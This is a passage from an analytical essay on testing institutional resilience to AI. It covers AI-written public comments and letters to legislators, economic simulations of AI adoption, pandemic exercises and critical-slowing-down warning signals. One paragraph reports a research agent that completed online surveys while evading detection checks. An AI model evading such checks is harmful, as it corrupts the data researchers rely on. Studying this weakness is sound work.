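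The experiment had ethical problems, since the agency had not agreed to it and the consultation concerned people's health insurance. Weiss consulted the Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney on ethics, limited the number of comments, and hid a short tag in each. On the first working day after the consultation closed, Weiss told the agency which comments to discard. These precautions were right, but they kept the experiment from answering the most important questions: whether the agency's staff would have noticed the comments during their analysis, and whether a thousand false comments could have changed the decision.

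AI contributes less to this weakness than it seems to, because the weakness existed long before good language models. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received some 22 million comments on its internet rules, and Weiss cites an analysis that found only about 800,000 of them likely to be unique and authentic. Campaigners had produced millions by swapping synonyms in a template. Researchers could identify those comments afterward because they resembled one another. Comments from a language model need not be similar, so they may be harder to identify.

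The Medicaid agency says it added safeguards in response to the experiment (Wisconsin Watch, 2023). This kind of weakness is a good one to look for because an agency can fix a comment form fairly cheaply.

### Letters to state legislators

The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran a larger test in 2020, which they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, and GPT-3 wrote more letters based on theirs. Kreps and Kriner then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3, and counted the replies.

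Legislators answered the AI's emails only about 2 percentage points less often than human-written ones. Reply rates were nearly identical on gun control and health policy, but the AI's were about 4 points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Some of the AI's mistakes were easy to catch, such as an email from a "Rebecca Johnson" who claimed to be a single father. Some legislators from small districts could spot a fake from the name alone. That gives them some protection, which a member of Congress with several hundred thousand constituents doesn't have.

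A reply is weak evidence that anyone believed the letter. A busy office may send the same answer to every letter, in which case equal reply rates would show only that nobody checked the letters. The test also couldn't show whether the letters affected a vote.

Weiss could withdraw the comments before anyone relied on them, but Kreps and Kriner could not undo the time legislators spent reading their emails. If each email took an office two minutes, the experiment used about 1,080 hours of public employees' time. That may be acceptable for one study, but it would be harder to justify every year in every state.

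### Repeats with newer models

Both experiments used models that are now very old. Nobody seems to have repeated either on a public institution with a current model, but newer evidence covers parts of the question.

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked 1,054 people to judge news articles, some written by people and some by six language models. Participants could not reliably tell which were which, even when the model was small enough to run on an ordinary computer. People who said they had expertise in the subject did somewhat better, so trained officials may also do better than the general public.

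Surveys, which several measures of resilience rely on, are also vulnerable to AI. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completed online surveys with coherent, plausible answers and evaded detection checks. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that this work overstates the danger and conflates separate risks. One of them works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it. Their objection is still fair, because showing that an agent can get into a survey doesn't establish how many agents are already there.

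Southern California's regional air pollution regulator has since faced a real flood of comments, which served as an unplanned test. In June 2025 its board was considering fees on gas furnaces and water heaters, and it received more than 20,000 emails opposing them, sent through a company that advertises AI tools for writing to officials. Such proposals usually draw a handful of comments. The board rejected the fees by 7 votes to 5. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that nobody knows how the campaign used AI, so its title claims more than the article supports. The board also had other reasons to hesitate. The campaign's organizer said almost 40 local governments opposed the fees, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue.

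The regulator's staff tried to check the emails by contacting a small sample of the supposed senders. Five answered. Two confirmed that they had written, and three knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of false emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. With a few hundred answers, the staff could have given the board a useful estimate before the vote, but they lacked the capacity to verify quickly who had written.

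An institution can fail a much simpler test that requires no AI. The comment form on Regulations.gov, the website most federal agencies use, let anyone who attached a file state how many people it represented, up to 999,999. Marcum and Haddad (2026) report in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that they tried this on a land management proposal, and the official count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. The government removed the question from the form in September 2026, about two months after they published the problem. It did not correct the old figures, so their test, unlike Weiss's comments, has left a false number in the public record. The proposal still shows 1,037,743 comments received and 4,477 posted.

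A bill introduced in July (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would go further by requiring guidance for agencies on verifying, as far as possible, that a human submitted each comment. Such checks would stop a program like Weiss's, but not a campaign that gets real people to click on letters they haven't read. They shouldn't stop someone who uses a chatbot to express their own view.

Over time, people may also stop writing letters if officials come to assume that letters are fake, and none of these tests can detect that. The Social Science Research Council describes a planned survey experiment on whether knowing about AI-written letters changes how Americans think about contacting their representatives.

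### A simulated economic crisis

Researchers can't stage a recession, so they have to use a model to test a whole economy. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) simulates what would happen if firms adopted AI very quickly. Its "stress test" is one academic's model of the American economy and, unlike the 2009 bank stress tests, doesn't examine any bank's books.

The mechanism is a loop. Firms replace workers with AI, so wages fall as a share of income. Workers spend more of each dollar than investors do, so total spending falls too. Firms with disappointing sales then look for savings and replace more workers. New kinds of work for people push the other way. In simplified form:

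change in labor share = new work for people − direct replacement by AI − 0.3 × shortfall in demand

The 0.3 represents how strongly firms react to weak sales by automating further. If it were zero, there would be no loop, and AI would have only its direct effect on jobs.

Chen starts the labor share at 56% and tries three growth rates for AI's capability. At 5% a year, the labor share declines slowly, much as it has in the past. At 20% a year, consumption is 5% to 12% lower after ten years if the government does nothing. At 40%, it is 15% to 30% lower. Chen compares the middle case to the 2007–2009 recession, but a decline spread over ten years would give households and governments far more time to adjust than one that took eighteen months.

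The model also covers damage to lending. Chen calculates that a borrower whose income is one and a half times the required debt payments has about a 2% chance of default each year. The chance rises to 18% if income falls permanently by 20%, and to 40% if it falls by 30%. As the buffer between income and debt payments shrinks, each dollar of lost income adds much more to the chance of default. Chen acknowledges that this would cause a national crisis only if many borrowers lost income together and could not renegotiate their loans.

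When Chen ran the model 2,000 times with different values for all its parameters, new work typically absorbed the people AI displaced. About 14% of the runs produced a crisis, defined as a shortfall in demand of more than 30%. Chen remarks that this is similar to the chance of a major financial crisis in a given decade. The comparison could mislead, because the 14% is the share of the chosen parameter combinations that end badly rather than the probability of a crisis. A researcher who thought fast AI growth less likely would sample it less often and get a smaller figure from the same model.

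Chen says the two assumptions that matter most are how fast AI improves and how fast new work appears. Chen set the rate of new work so that it roughly balances displacement when AI improves by 5% a year and falls behind at 20%. The difference between the mild and severe cases therefore partly results from this choice. We also can't easily tell which case we are in, because no benchmark measures capability in the model's units.

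A third assumption of the model, which is easier to check, is that workers spend 85 cents of each extra dollar and owners of capital only 15 cents, although Chen cites estimates of 30 to 40 cents for owners. Suppose the labor share falls from 56% to 46% while output stays the same.

| Owners spend | Consumption before, % of output | Consumption after, % of output | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
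| 15 cents per dollar | 54.2 | 47.2 | 13% |
| 35 cents per dollar | 63.0 | 58.0 | 8% |

With the more realistic figure, the same loss of wages does about three-fifths as much damage, and the feedback loop is weaker in each round. Chen calls the lower figure deliberately cautious, which is reasonable in a stress test as long as nobody quotes the result as a forecast. The model also assumes that AI doesn't lower prices enough to make up for lost wages. Chen derives a threshold at which the decline becomes explosive, but the signs in the printed proof are inconsistent, so the simulations are more reliable.

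There is little evidence that the loop has started. Among 22 groups of occupations, those more exposed to AI had slower wage growth between 2019 and 2023, but that was already true between 2015 and 2019, and the change between the two periods was not statistically significant.

The most useful results concern timing. In the 20% case, large transfers to households keep the labor share above 40% if they begin within six months, while small transfers that arrive more than two years late do not prevent a collapse. Chen estimates that a new transfer program takes one to three years to legislate and set up, so a government that waited for clear proof of a crisis would probably act too late. Chen also lists results that would count against the model by 2028. One is that borrowers with excellent credit in technology hubs fall behind on their mortgages no more often than people elsewhere. Anyone with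 access to credit records could check this.

### Exercises that came before COVID-19

Governments also rehearse emergencies. In October 2016, Britain ran Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a severe flu pandemic that involved more than 900 people. The exercise showed that the country's plans could not meet the pandemic's extreme demands, and that care services for older people would struggle if hospitals discharged patients to them. The government later moved many of the officials responsible for follow-up work to planning for a disorderly exit from the European Union, and much of the follow-up work was unfinished when COVID-19 arrived.

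The United States ran the Crimson Contagion exercise between January and August 2019. In its scenario, a new flu spread from China, reached Chicago and killed 586,000 Americans. During the exercise, federal agencies were unsure which of them was in charge, and the country could not produce enough masks and other supplies. Both problems reappeared in the spring of 2020.

The two exercises detected real weaknesses before the shock came, one of them more than three years before, which would be enough time to train caseworkers or build a stockpile. The 2009 bank test was more successful largely because the government followed it with a dollar figure for each bank, a deadline and public money in reserve. Participants in Cygnus produced a list of lessons, but no one had to close the gaps by a set date. The lack of required follow-up may help explain why countries' records of rehearsing their emergency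 plans had no clear relationship to their deaths from COVID-19.

### AI in power grids and water systems

The need to test infrastructure is becoming more urgent as operators rely on AI. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, December 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, proposes an agenda for making AI in critical infrastructure more resilient. It compares the present to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, which has left them struggling with cyberattacks ever since. A faulty AI model at a bank may send someone an unnecessary fraud alert, but one that controls a water system could cut off the supply.

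They broadly propose applying the methods engineers already use when they add new technology to critical systems, and doing so now. They argue that changing course will be very expensive once AI is deeply built in, and they expect AI to displace the people who could otherwise step in when something goes wrong. They address the agenda to federal and state governments and to businesses.

*Load-Bearing* points out that grid operators increasingly use AI to manage electricity, while AI runs in data centers that need electricity, water and communications. An exercise that switches off only the AI, or only the power, would miss the case in which each failure prolongs the other. Utilities could test that case by simulating both failures at once and timing how long staff take to restart the grid by hand.

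### When people know it is a test

A stress test can reveal fragility before a disaster does, but it covers only the shocks that someone thought of. British planners had prepared mainly for flu, and European regulators in 2011 set no pass mark for cash.

People also behave differently when they know they are being tested. Before a scheduled exercise, a hospital may put its best nurses on the shift and check its equipment. Weiss, Kreps and Kriner avoided this by deceiving the people they tested, which is hard to defend as a routine practice. As a reasonable compromise, the head of an agency could agree in advance that testers will submit false comments or invented claims at some point during the year. Staff would know that such tests happen, but not when, and the testers would keep a list of the false submissions so that none affected a real decision.

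### Testing every year, with and without AI

A single test shows resilience at only one point in time, so measuring a loss requires repeated tests. Suppose 40 benefits offices want AI, and a lottery decides which 20 get it in 2027 and which 20 wait until 2031. Every year, each office goes through a simulated recession, with twice its usual number of claims, all invented. Offices with AI do this on two days, once with the AI on and once with it off, in random order. The score is the share of claims the office decides correctly by the end of the day.

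| Offices | AI during the test | Score in 2027 | Score in 2030 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Got AI in 2027 | On | 80% | 84% | +4 |
| Got AI in 2027 | Off | 70% | 55% | −15 |
| Still waiting | None | 70% | 64% | −6 |

In these invented results, offices with AI got better at handling a recession but much worse at handling one during an AI outage. The offices still waiting for AI also got worse, perhaps because of budget cuts that affected everyone. Subtracting their 6-point decline from the 15-point decline in offices with AI leaves 9 points due to AI, through staff cuts, lost skill or both.

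An analyst with data only from the offices that have AI would wrongly attribute the whole 15-point decline to AI. The analyst would also overstate AI's benefit in 2030 as 29 points, the gap between AI on and AI off. The actual benefit is 20 points, the amount by which these offices beat those still waiting for AI. The other 9 points exist only because the offices with AI have become worse at working without it.

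Offices with AI gain 20 points when it works and lose 9 when it fails, so they score higher on average unless the AI is down in more than about 69% of recessions. But suppose people can't pay their rent if an office decides fewer than 60% of its claims. The waiting offices would stay above 60%, while the offices with AI would fall below it whenever the AI failed. A pass mark like the ones in the bank tests would identify this danger, which the average score doesn't show.

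Forty offices would be just enough to distinguish the 9-point estimate from zero. If the three-year change in scores typically varies by about 12 points between offices, the estimate would have a margin of error of nearly 8 points. With 80 offices, the margin would shrink to about 5 points.

The invented claims would have to be new every year but equally difficult, or staff would improve just by remembering them. The waiting offices would also have to keep their staff from using chatbots on their own phones, and the lottery would have to stay in force for several years while managers pressed for the software. That last condition may be the hardest to meet and is best arranged before the offices buy anything.

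## Statistical warning signs before a breakdown

Simulating a recession in 40 offices every year would be expensive, but institutions already go through many small disturbances, such as a week of flu absences or an afternoon server outage. If an institution takes longer and longer to recover from them, it may be close to a breakdown. This pattern, called critical slowing down, is appealing as a warning sign because an analyst could in principle detect it from ordinary records without knowing what is wrong.

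### How critical slowing down works

*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviews the theory, which applies to systems with a threshold, such as lakes that can turn from clear to murky. Far from the threshold, strong forces pull the system back to normal after a disturbance. Those forces weaken as the threshold gets closer, so recovery slows, and at the threshold the system no longer recovers. In models, recovery usually starts to slow long before the threshold.

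In the simplest mathematical version, x(t) is the system's distance from normal at time t:

x(t+1) = φx(t) + noise

Here φ is the share of a disturbance that remains one step later, and the noise is a new random disturbance with standard deviation σ. Suppose x is a benefits office's monthly claims backlog relative to its normal level. If φ is 0.5, an outage that adds 100 claims leaves 50 of them after one month and 25 after two. If φ is 0.9, the same outage leaves 90 after one month and 53 after six.

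When disturbances last longer, they pile up, so the backlog also varies more. Each month's variance V is the φ²V left over from last month plus σ² from new noise, so V = σ²/(1 − φ²).

| φ | Time for half of a disturbance to fade | Variance of the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 month | 1.3σ² |
| 0.7 | 1.9 months | 2.0σ² |
| 0.9 | 6.6 months | 5.3σ² |
| 0.95 | 13.5 months | 10.3σ² |

In this model, φ is also the correlation between one month's backlog and the next, known as the autocorrelation. An analyst can therefore look for two warning signs, rising autocorrelation and rising variance.

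Variance is the less reliable sign because larger disturbances can raise it too. If φ stays at 0.5 but the disturbances double in size, the variance also rises to 5.3σ². An office that faces bigger shocks would show the same variance as one that has become much slower to recover. This ambiguity is serious for AI, which could both cause shocks and weaken the capacity to handle them.

The theory has good support in simple systems. Scheffer and colleagues cite experiments with lasers and nerve cells that confirmed it, and a study that found rising autocorrelation before all eight ancient climate shifts it examined.

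### Farmers, builders and students

Results from lasers may not carry over to societies, because people notice trouble and react to it. The oldest evidence from human societies comes from Europe's early farmers. *Statistical study offers evidence of warning signs before Neolithic community collapse* (2016) describes how Sean Downey, Randall Haas and Stephen Shennan used radiocarbon dates of archaeological finds to estimate population in nine regions where it grew quickly after farming arrived and later collapsed. In seven of the nine, both autocorrelation and variance rose before the collapse.

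Simulations suggested that dating errors and uneven preservation were unlikely to explain the pattern. It could still be due to chance, since nine coin tosses give at least seven heads about 9% of the time. The actual result is somewhat less likely to be luck than that, because two measures had to rise together.

The warnings were also a very imprecise guide to timing. Around Paris, according to IFLScience's *warning signs detected for collapse of ancient populations*, they appeared about 6,800 and 6,300 years ago, or about 575 and 75 years before the population crashed around 6,225 years ago.

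Much better records exist for the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) used tree rings in old building timbers to count the trees that people felled each year over eight centuries. Construction collapsed five times, and most collapses coincided with changes in how people built, made pottery and organized their villages.

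The autocorrelation of tree cutting rose for decades before four of the five collapses. The probability of getting these trends by chance, estimated from randomized data, was 0.0038. Bad harvests alone don't explain the collapses, because earlier harvests had been just as bad or worse without causing one. Archaeologists have also found signs of growing violence toward the end of three of the periods.

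The exception was the most dramatic collapse, in the late 1200s, when the remaining farmers left the Four Corners region entirely during a severe climatic downturn. The trends beforehand were erratic. The record for those last decades is short, so noise may have hidden a real signal. But the team thinks outside pressures drove this departure, in which case no slowing would have preceded it.

In the largest modern study, *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out*, Saqr, López-Pernas and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.67 million attempts at math problems by 9,401 students on a German digital learning platform. They calculated six indicators for each student, including autocorrelation and variability, and counted a warning when an indicator was unusually far from its earlier values at least twice in a row. By this measure, 88.2% of the students showed warnings before they stopped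 practicing.

That figure is much less impressive than it sounds, because the data set contained only students who had dropped out. Without a comparison group, there is no way to tell how many students who kept going would also have triggered a warning. The method also gave each student many chances to trigger one. Two of the six indicators contain the same information, since one is 1 minus the other, which leaves five distinct indicators. If each of these independently had a 35% chance of giving a false alarm at some point, about 88% of healthy students would get a warning.

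The timing of the warnings is also ambiguous. Only 0.1% came in the first quarter of students' records, which Saqr and colleagues take as a sign of slowing down before a collapse. But the method used a window of 50 problems, and the average student solved only 178, so warnings that early were hardly possible. The last quarter had slightly fewer warnings than the third, although in theory the signals should strengthen toward the end. Among students whose warnings all came in the first half, 59% later scored better.

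### Markets, lakes and bees

Stock markets are a good place to look for critical slowing down because they produce long daily records and occasionally crash. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* (Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2016) examined three American and two European markets and found little or no upward trend in autocorrelation before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008.

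Variance did rise before the crashes. Guttal and colleagues conclude that random shocks grew until they could cause a crash even far from a threshold, and that the markets were probably not approaching one. This is the case in which φ stays the same and σ grows.

Rising variance might still be a useful warning. In 115 years of Dow Jones data, researchers found 16 periods when variance rose very strongly. Nine were linked to a major or minor crisis, and seven to none. One of these periods began in December 1995, more than four years before the dot-com crash, so an investor who sold immediately would have missed most of the boom. Other researchers still think crashes are critical transitions. *Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets* looks for warnings in the changing network of links within markets.

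The method has also had disappointing results in ecology, where it first became popular. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study that found these signals of limited use in real lake data, and a 2026 study that found no slowing down before American measles outbreaks. It also points out that some well-known ecological shifts may never have involved the kind of threshold that produces these signals.

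One study followed ten honey bee hives in northern Italy. Five were infested with parasitic mites, and four of those collapsed. All five treated hives survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes from August to November 2018.

Proverbio's team scored each indicator by how well it separated failing hives from healthy ones. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

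| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the failing hives, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in healthy hives. A falling average temperature was a better warning sign, and using it requires no theory of thresholds. Ten hives are too few to score these warning signs precisely, and temperature is only a rough measure of a colony's strength.

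The team's simulations suggest that better sensors would not fix the problem. In a mathematical model of a colony that does have a threshold, a year of data never produced a lasting, statistically significant warning, however often the simulated sensor took readings. Clear signals needed about 1,600 days of data, but mites and the virus they carry can destroy a colony in one or two years.

### Choosing cases because they collapsed

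Much of the encouraging evidence has a weakness that Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings described in 2012. If researchers study only systems that collapsed, they learn how often a signal came before a collapse. A government needs to know how often a signal is followed by a collapse, which could be very different. Confusing the two is known as the prosecutor's fallacy.

Boettiger and Hastings also found that selecting systems because they collapsed can produce false warning signs. They simulated systems that were not approaching any threshold and picked out the ones that had collapsed by chance. Common warning signs appeared too often in those records. A stable system usually collapses only after a run of chance shocks in the same direction, which looks a lot like slow recovery.

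This problem applies directly to the studies of the Neolithic regions and the students. The Pueblo study is less exposed to it because it also covers long periods without a collapse, but it still tests the trends leading up to known collapses.

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes an experiment in which researchers gradually added large predators to a lake over three years to destabilize its food web, while monitoring a neighboring lake that they left alone. Statistical warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the food web had finished changing. This is some of the best evidence that the method can work outside a laboratory, though it involved only one altered lake, and the researchers knew in advance which lake to watch.

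### Why most alarms would be false

Even a fairly good test gives mostly false alarms when collapse is rare. Suppose 5% of 1,000 benefits offices will collapse in the next few years, and a test flags 80% of those that will and 20% of those that won't.

| | Will collapse | Won't collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| No alarm | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

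Only 40 of the 230 alarms, about 17%, are correct. An alarm is useful because it raises an office's estimated risk of collapse from 5% to 17%, but an official who expected a collapse after every alarm would usually be wrong. If 1% of offices were going to collapse instead of 5%, only 4% of alarms would be correct.

Reducing false alarms would help more than detecting more collapses. With a 5% false alarm rate, 46% of alarms would be correct. If the test instead detected every collapse but kept its 20% false alarm rate, only 21% would be correct. Measuring the false alarm rate requires studying many institutions that did not collapse, but researchers have so far mostly studied ones that did.

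### What goes wrong with data on whole societies

Most measures of a society's condition come out once a year or less often, which is far too infrequent for detecting a rise in autocorrelation. In the benefits office example, a disturbance that fades by half each month has vanished by the next year's count. When φ rises to 0.9, about 28% of it remains after a year. With ten yearly figures, an analyst would therefore have to detect a rise in autocorrelation from about 0 to 0.28 with a margin of error of about 0.6. With ten years of monthly figures, the rise would be from 0.5 to 0.9 and the margin of error would be 0.15 or less.

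The Pueblo study used 60-year windows for most periods, but the World Risk Poll has produced just three rounds of resilience scores. Only four years have passed since ChatGPT's release.

Trends can also produce false warnings. When a figure falls steadily, as the American labor share has, each value is close to the one before, so autocorrelation is high even if recovery has not slowed. Analysts therefore subtract a smooth curve before measuring autocorrelation. But Scheffer and colleagues warn that the results depend on how analysts do this, and in a short series the curve can easily remove slow recoveries along with the trend.

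*Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) offers a partial solution. Variance should rise faster and faster near a threshold, so the method raises an alarm only if an accelerating curve fits the data much better than a straight line. In one set of 100 simulations, it detected the threshold every time but often estimated its location poorly. The tests used at least eight steps of 100 observations each, and 800 observations would take a little over two years to collect daily or 67 years to collect monthly.

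Some collapses would give no warning even with perfect data. Critical slowing down appears only when conditions change slowly compared with the time a system needs to recover. If an agency replaces half its caseworkers with software in one month, it goes from safe to fragile in a single step, with no gradual slowing to detect. A rare, extreme shock can also destroy a system that was far from its threshold.

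*The Invisible Cliff* gives another example, a model of farmers who settle empty land. They live comfortably for a long time while their numbers grow, then become poor quite suddenly. Population growth stays high until shortly before the change, so it gives them little warning.

Slower recovery alone doesn't show that AI is the cause. An office could recover more slowly because it has come to depend on AI or because its budget was cut, and φ would rise in the same way. A difference-in-differences comparison of recovery times between offices that adopted AI and similar ones that did not could help separate the two causes.

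Institutions could make this easier by recording the size of every outage or staff shortage and the number of days it took to clear the extra work. This requires far less data than estimating φ from random fluctuations, although a loss of spare capacity would usually show up sooner if the institution measures it.

### A model of science under strain

In *Below the Surface*, Sobkowicz (2026) tries to apply these ideas to a whole institution, science. The number of published papers has grown almost continuously for three centuries, but Sobkowicz argues that this growth can hide damage, such as rewards for quantity over quality and too few attempts to repeat earlier results. In one large psychology project, researchers could reproduce only 36 of 97 published findings.

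The paper borrows the idea of a threshold that is hard to cross back over from ecology, and the mathematics of metal that slowly deforms or corrodes under a steady load until it breaks from engineering. Sobkowicz adds an opponent, which neither field has, who studies the system and attacks its weakest part, for instance by manufacturing doubt about a particular scientific finding.

That addition is sensible for any society facing deliberate disinformation, but it makes statistical warnings harder to interpret. The simple model assumes that the noise stays the same, and an opponent can change it by varying the size or timing of attacks.

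Researchers cannot find the breaking point of science by testing hundreds of copies, as engineers do with metal bars. Sobkowicz does not claim that science is close to a tipping point, and writes that researchers still have to build and validate early-warning indicators.

### How much time a warning leaves

A warning is useful only if it comes early enough for someone to act on it:

useful warning = time to threshold − detection delay − response time

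The time to threshold starts when recovery begins to slow. The detection delay includes the time needed to collect enough data and publish it.

Suppose a benefits office will reach its threshold in 60 months. The slowing takes 30 months to show up clearly, the figures come out 6 months later, and hiring and training new caseworkers takes another 30 months. The useful warning is 60 − 36 − 30 = −6 months, so the new staff would arrive six months too late even though the alarm was correct.

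Bee colonies are a real case in which the warning comes too late. A colony collapses within two years, but detection takes about 1,600 days, so the warning comes at least 870 days after the collapse, not counting time for treatment.

Response time is often the easiest term to change. If the office kept a list of former caseworkers who could return within six months, its useful warning would rise from −6 months to 18 months. Faster publication could add at most 6 months. The time to threshold is the hardest term to estimate, and rapid adoption of AI could shorten it without anyone noticing.

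Governments also tend to respond late. *Is society caught up in a Death Spiral?* argues that declining societies often resist change until a smooth adjustment is impossible, partly because people are reluctant to give up what they have invested in and partly because elites benefit from the existing order. A realistic estimate of response time should include the months or years spent arguing about whether the warning is real.

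### Acting early or waiting for proof

Whether to act on a weak signal depends on what each mistake costs. In the example of 1,000 offices, suppose that strengthening an office costs $2 million, that a collapse costs $20 million, and that strengthening always works if it happens in time.

A government could strengthen all 230 offices flagged by an alarm. It could also wait for proof, which would identify the 40 offices that need strengthening but come in time to save only 10. Or it could inspect all 230 for $100,000 each and strengthen only those 40. Allowing for some delay from the inspections, this might save 30.

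| Policy | Spending | Collapses prevented | Losses avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every alarm | $460 million | 40 | $800 million | $340 million |
| Wait for proof | $80 million | 10 | $200 million | $120 million |
| Inspect first | $103 million | 30 | $600 million | $497 million |

In this example, acting on every alarm is better than waiting for proof, even though 83% of the alarms are false, because a collapse costs ten times as much as preventing one. If strengthening an office cost $4 million, acting on every alarm would lose $120 million, while waiting would still gain $40 million. Waiting would also be better at the original price if proof came in time to save more than about half of the 40 offices.

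The table leaves out the effect of false alarms on trust. After spending money on 190 offices that were never in danger, a legislature might ignore the next warning.

Inspecting first works best in this example, but that depends on whether inspectors can tell which offices are in danger. They could check how many staff can still decide claims by hand and how long the office took to recover from its last outage. Cheap, easily reversed precautions, such as keeping in touch with former caseworkers, don't need to wait for an inspection. Proverbio and colleagues similarly note that an unreliable alert a month early could still be useful if it led a beekeeper to take preventive action.
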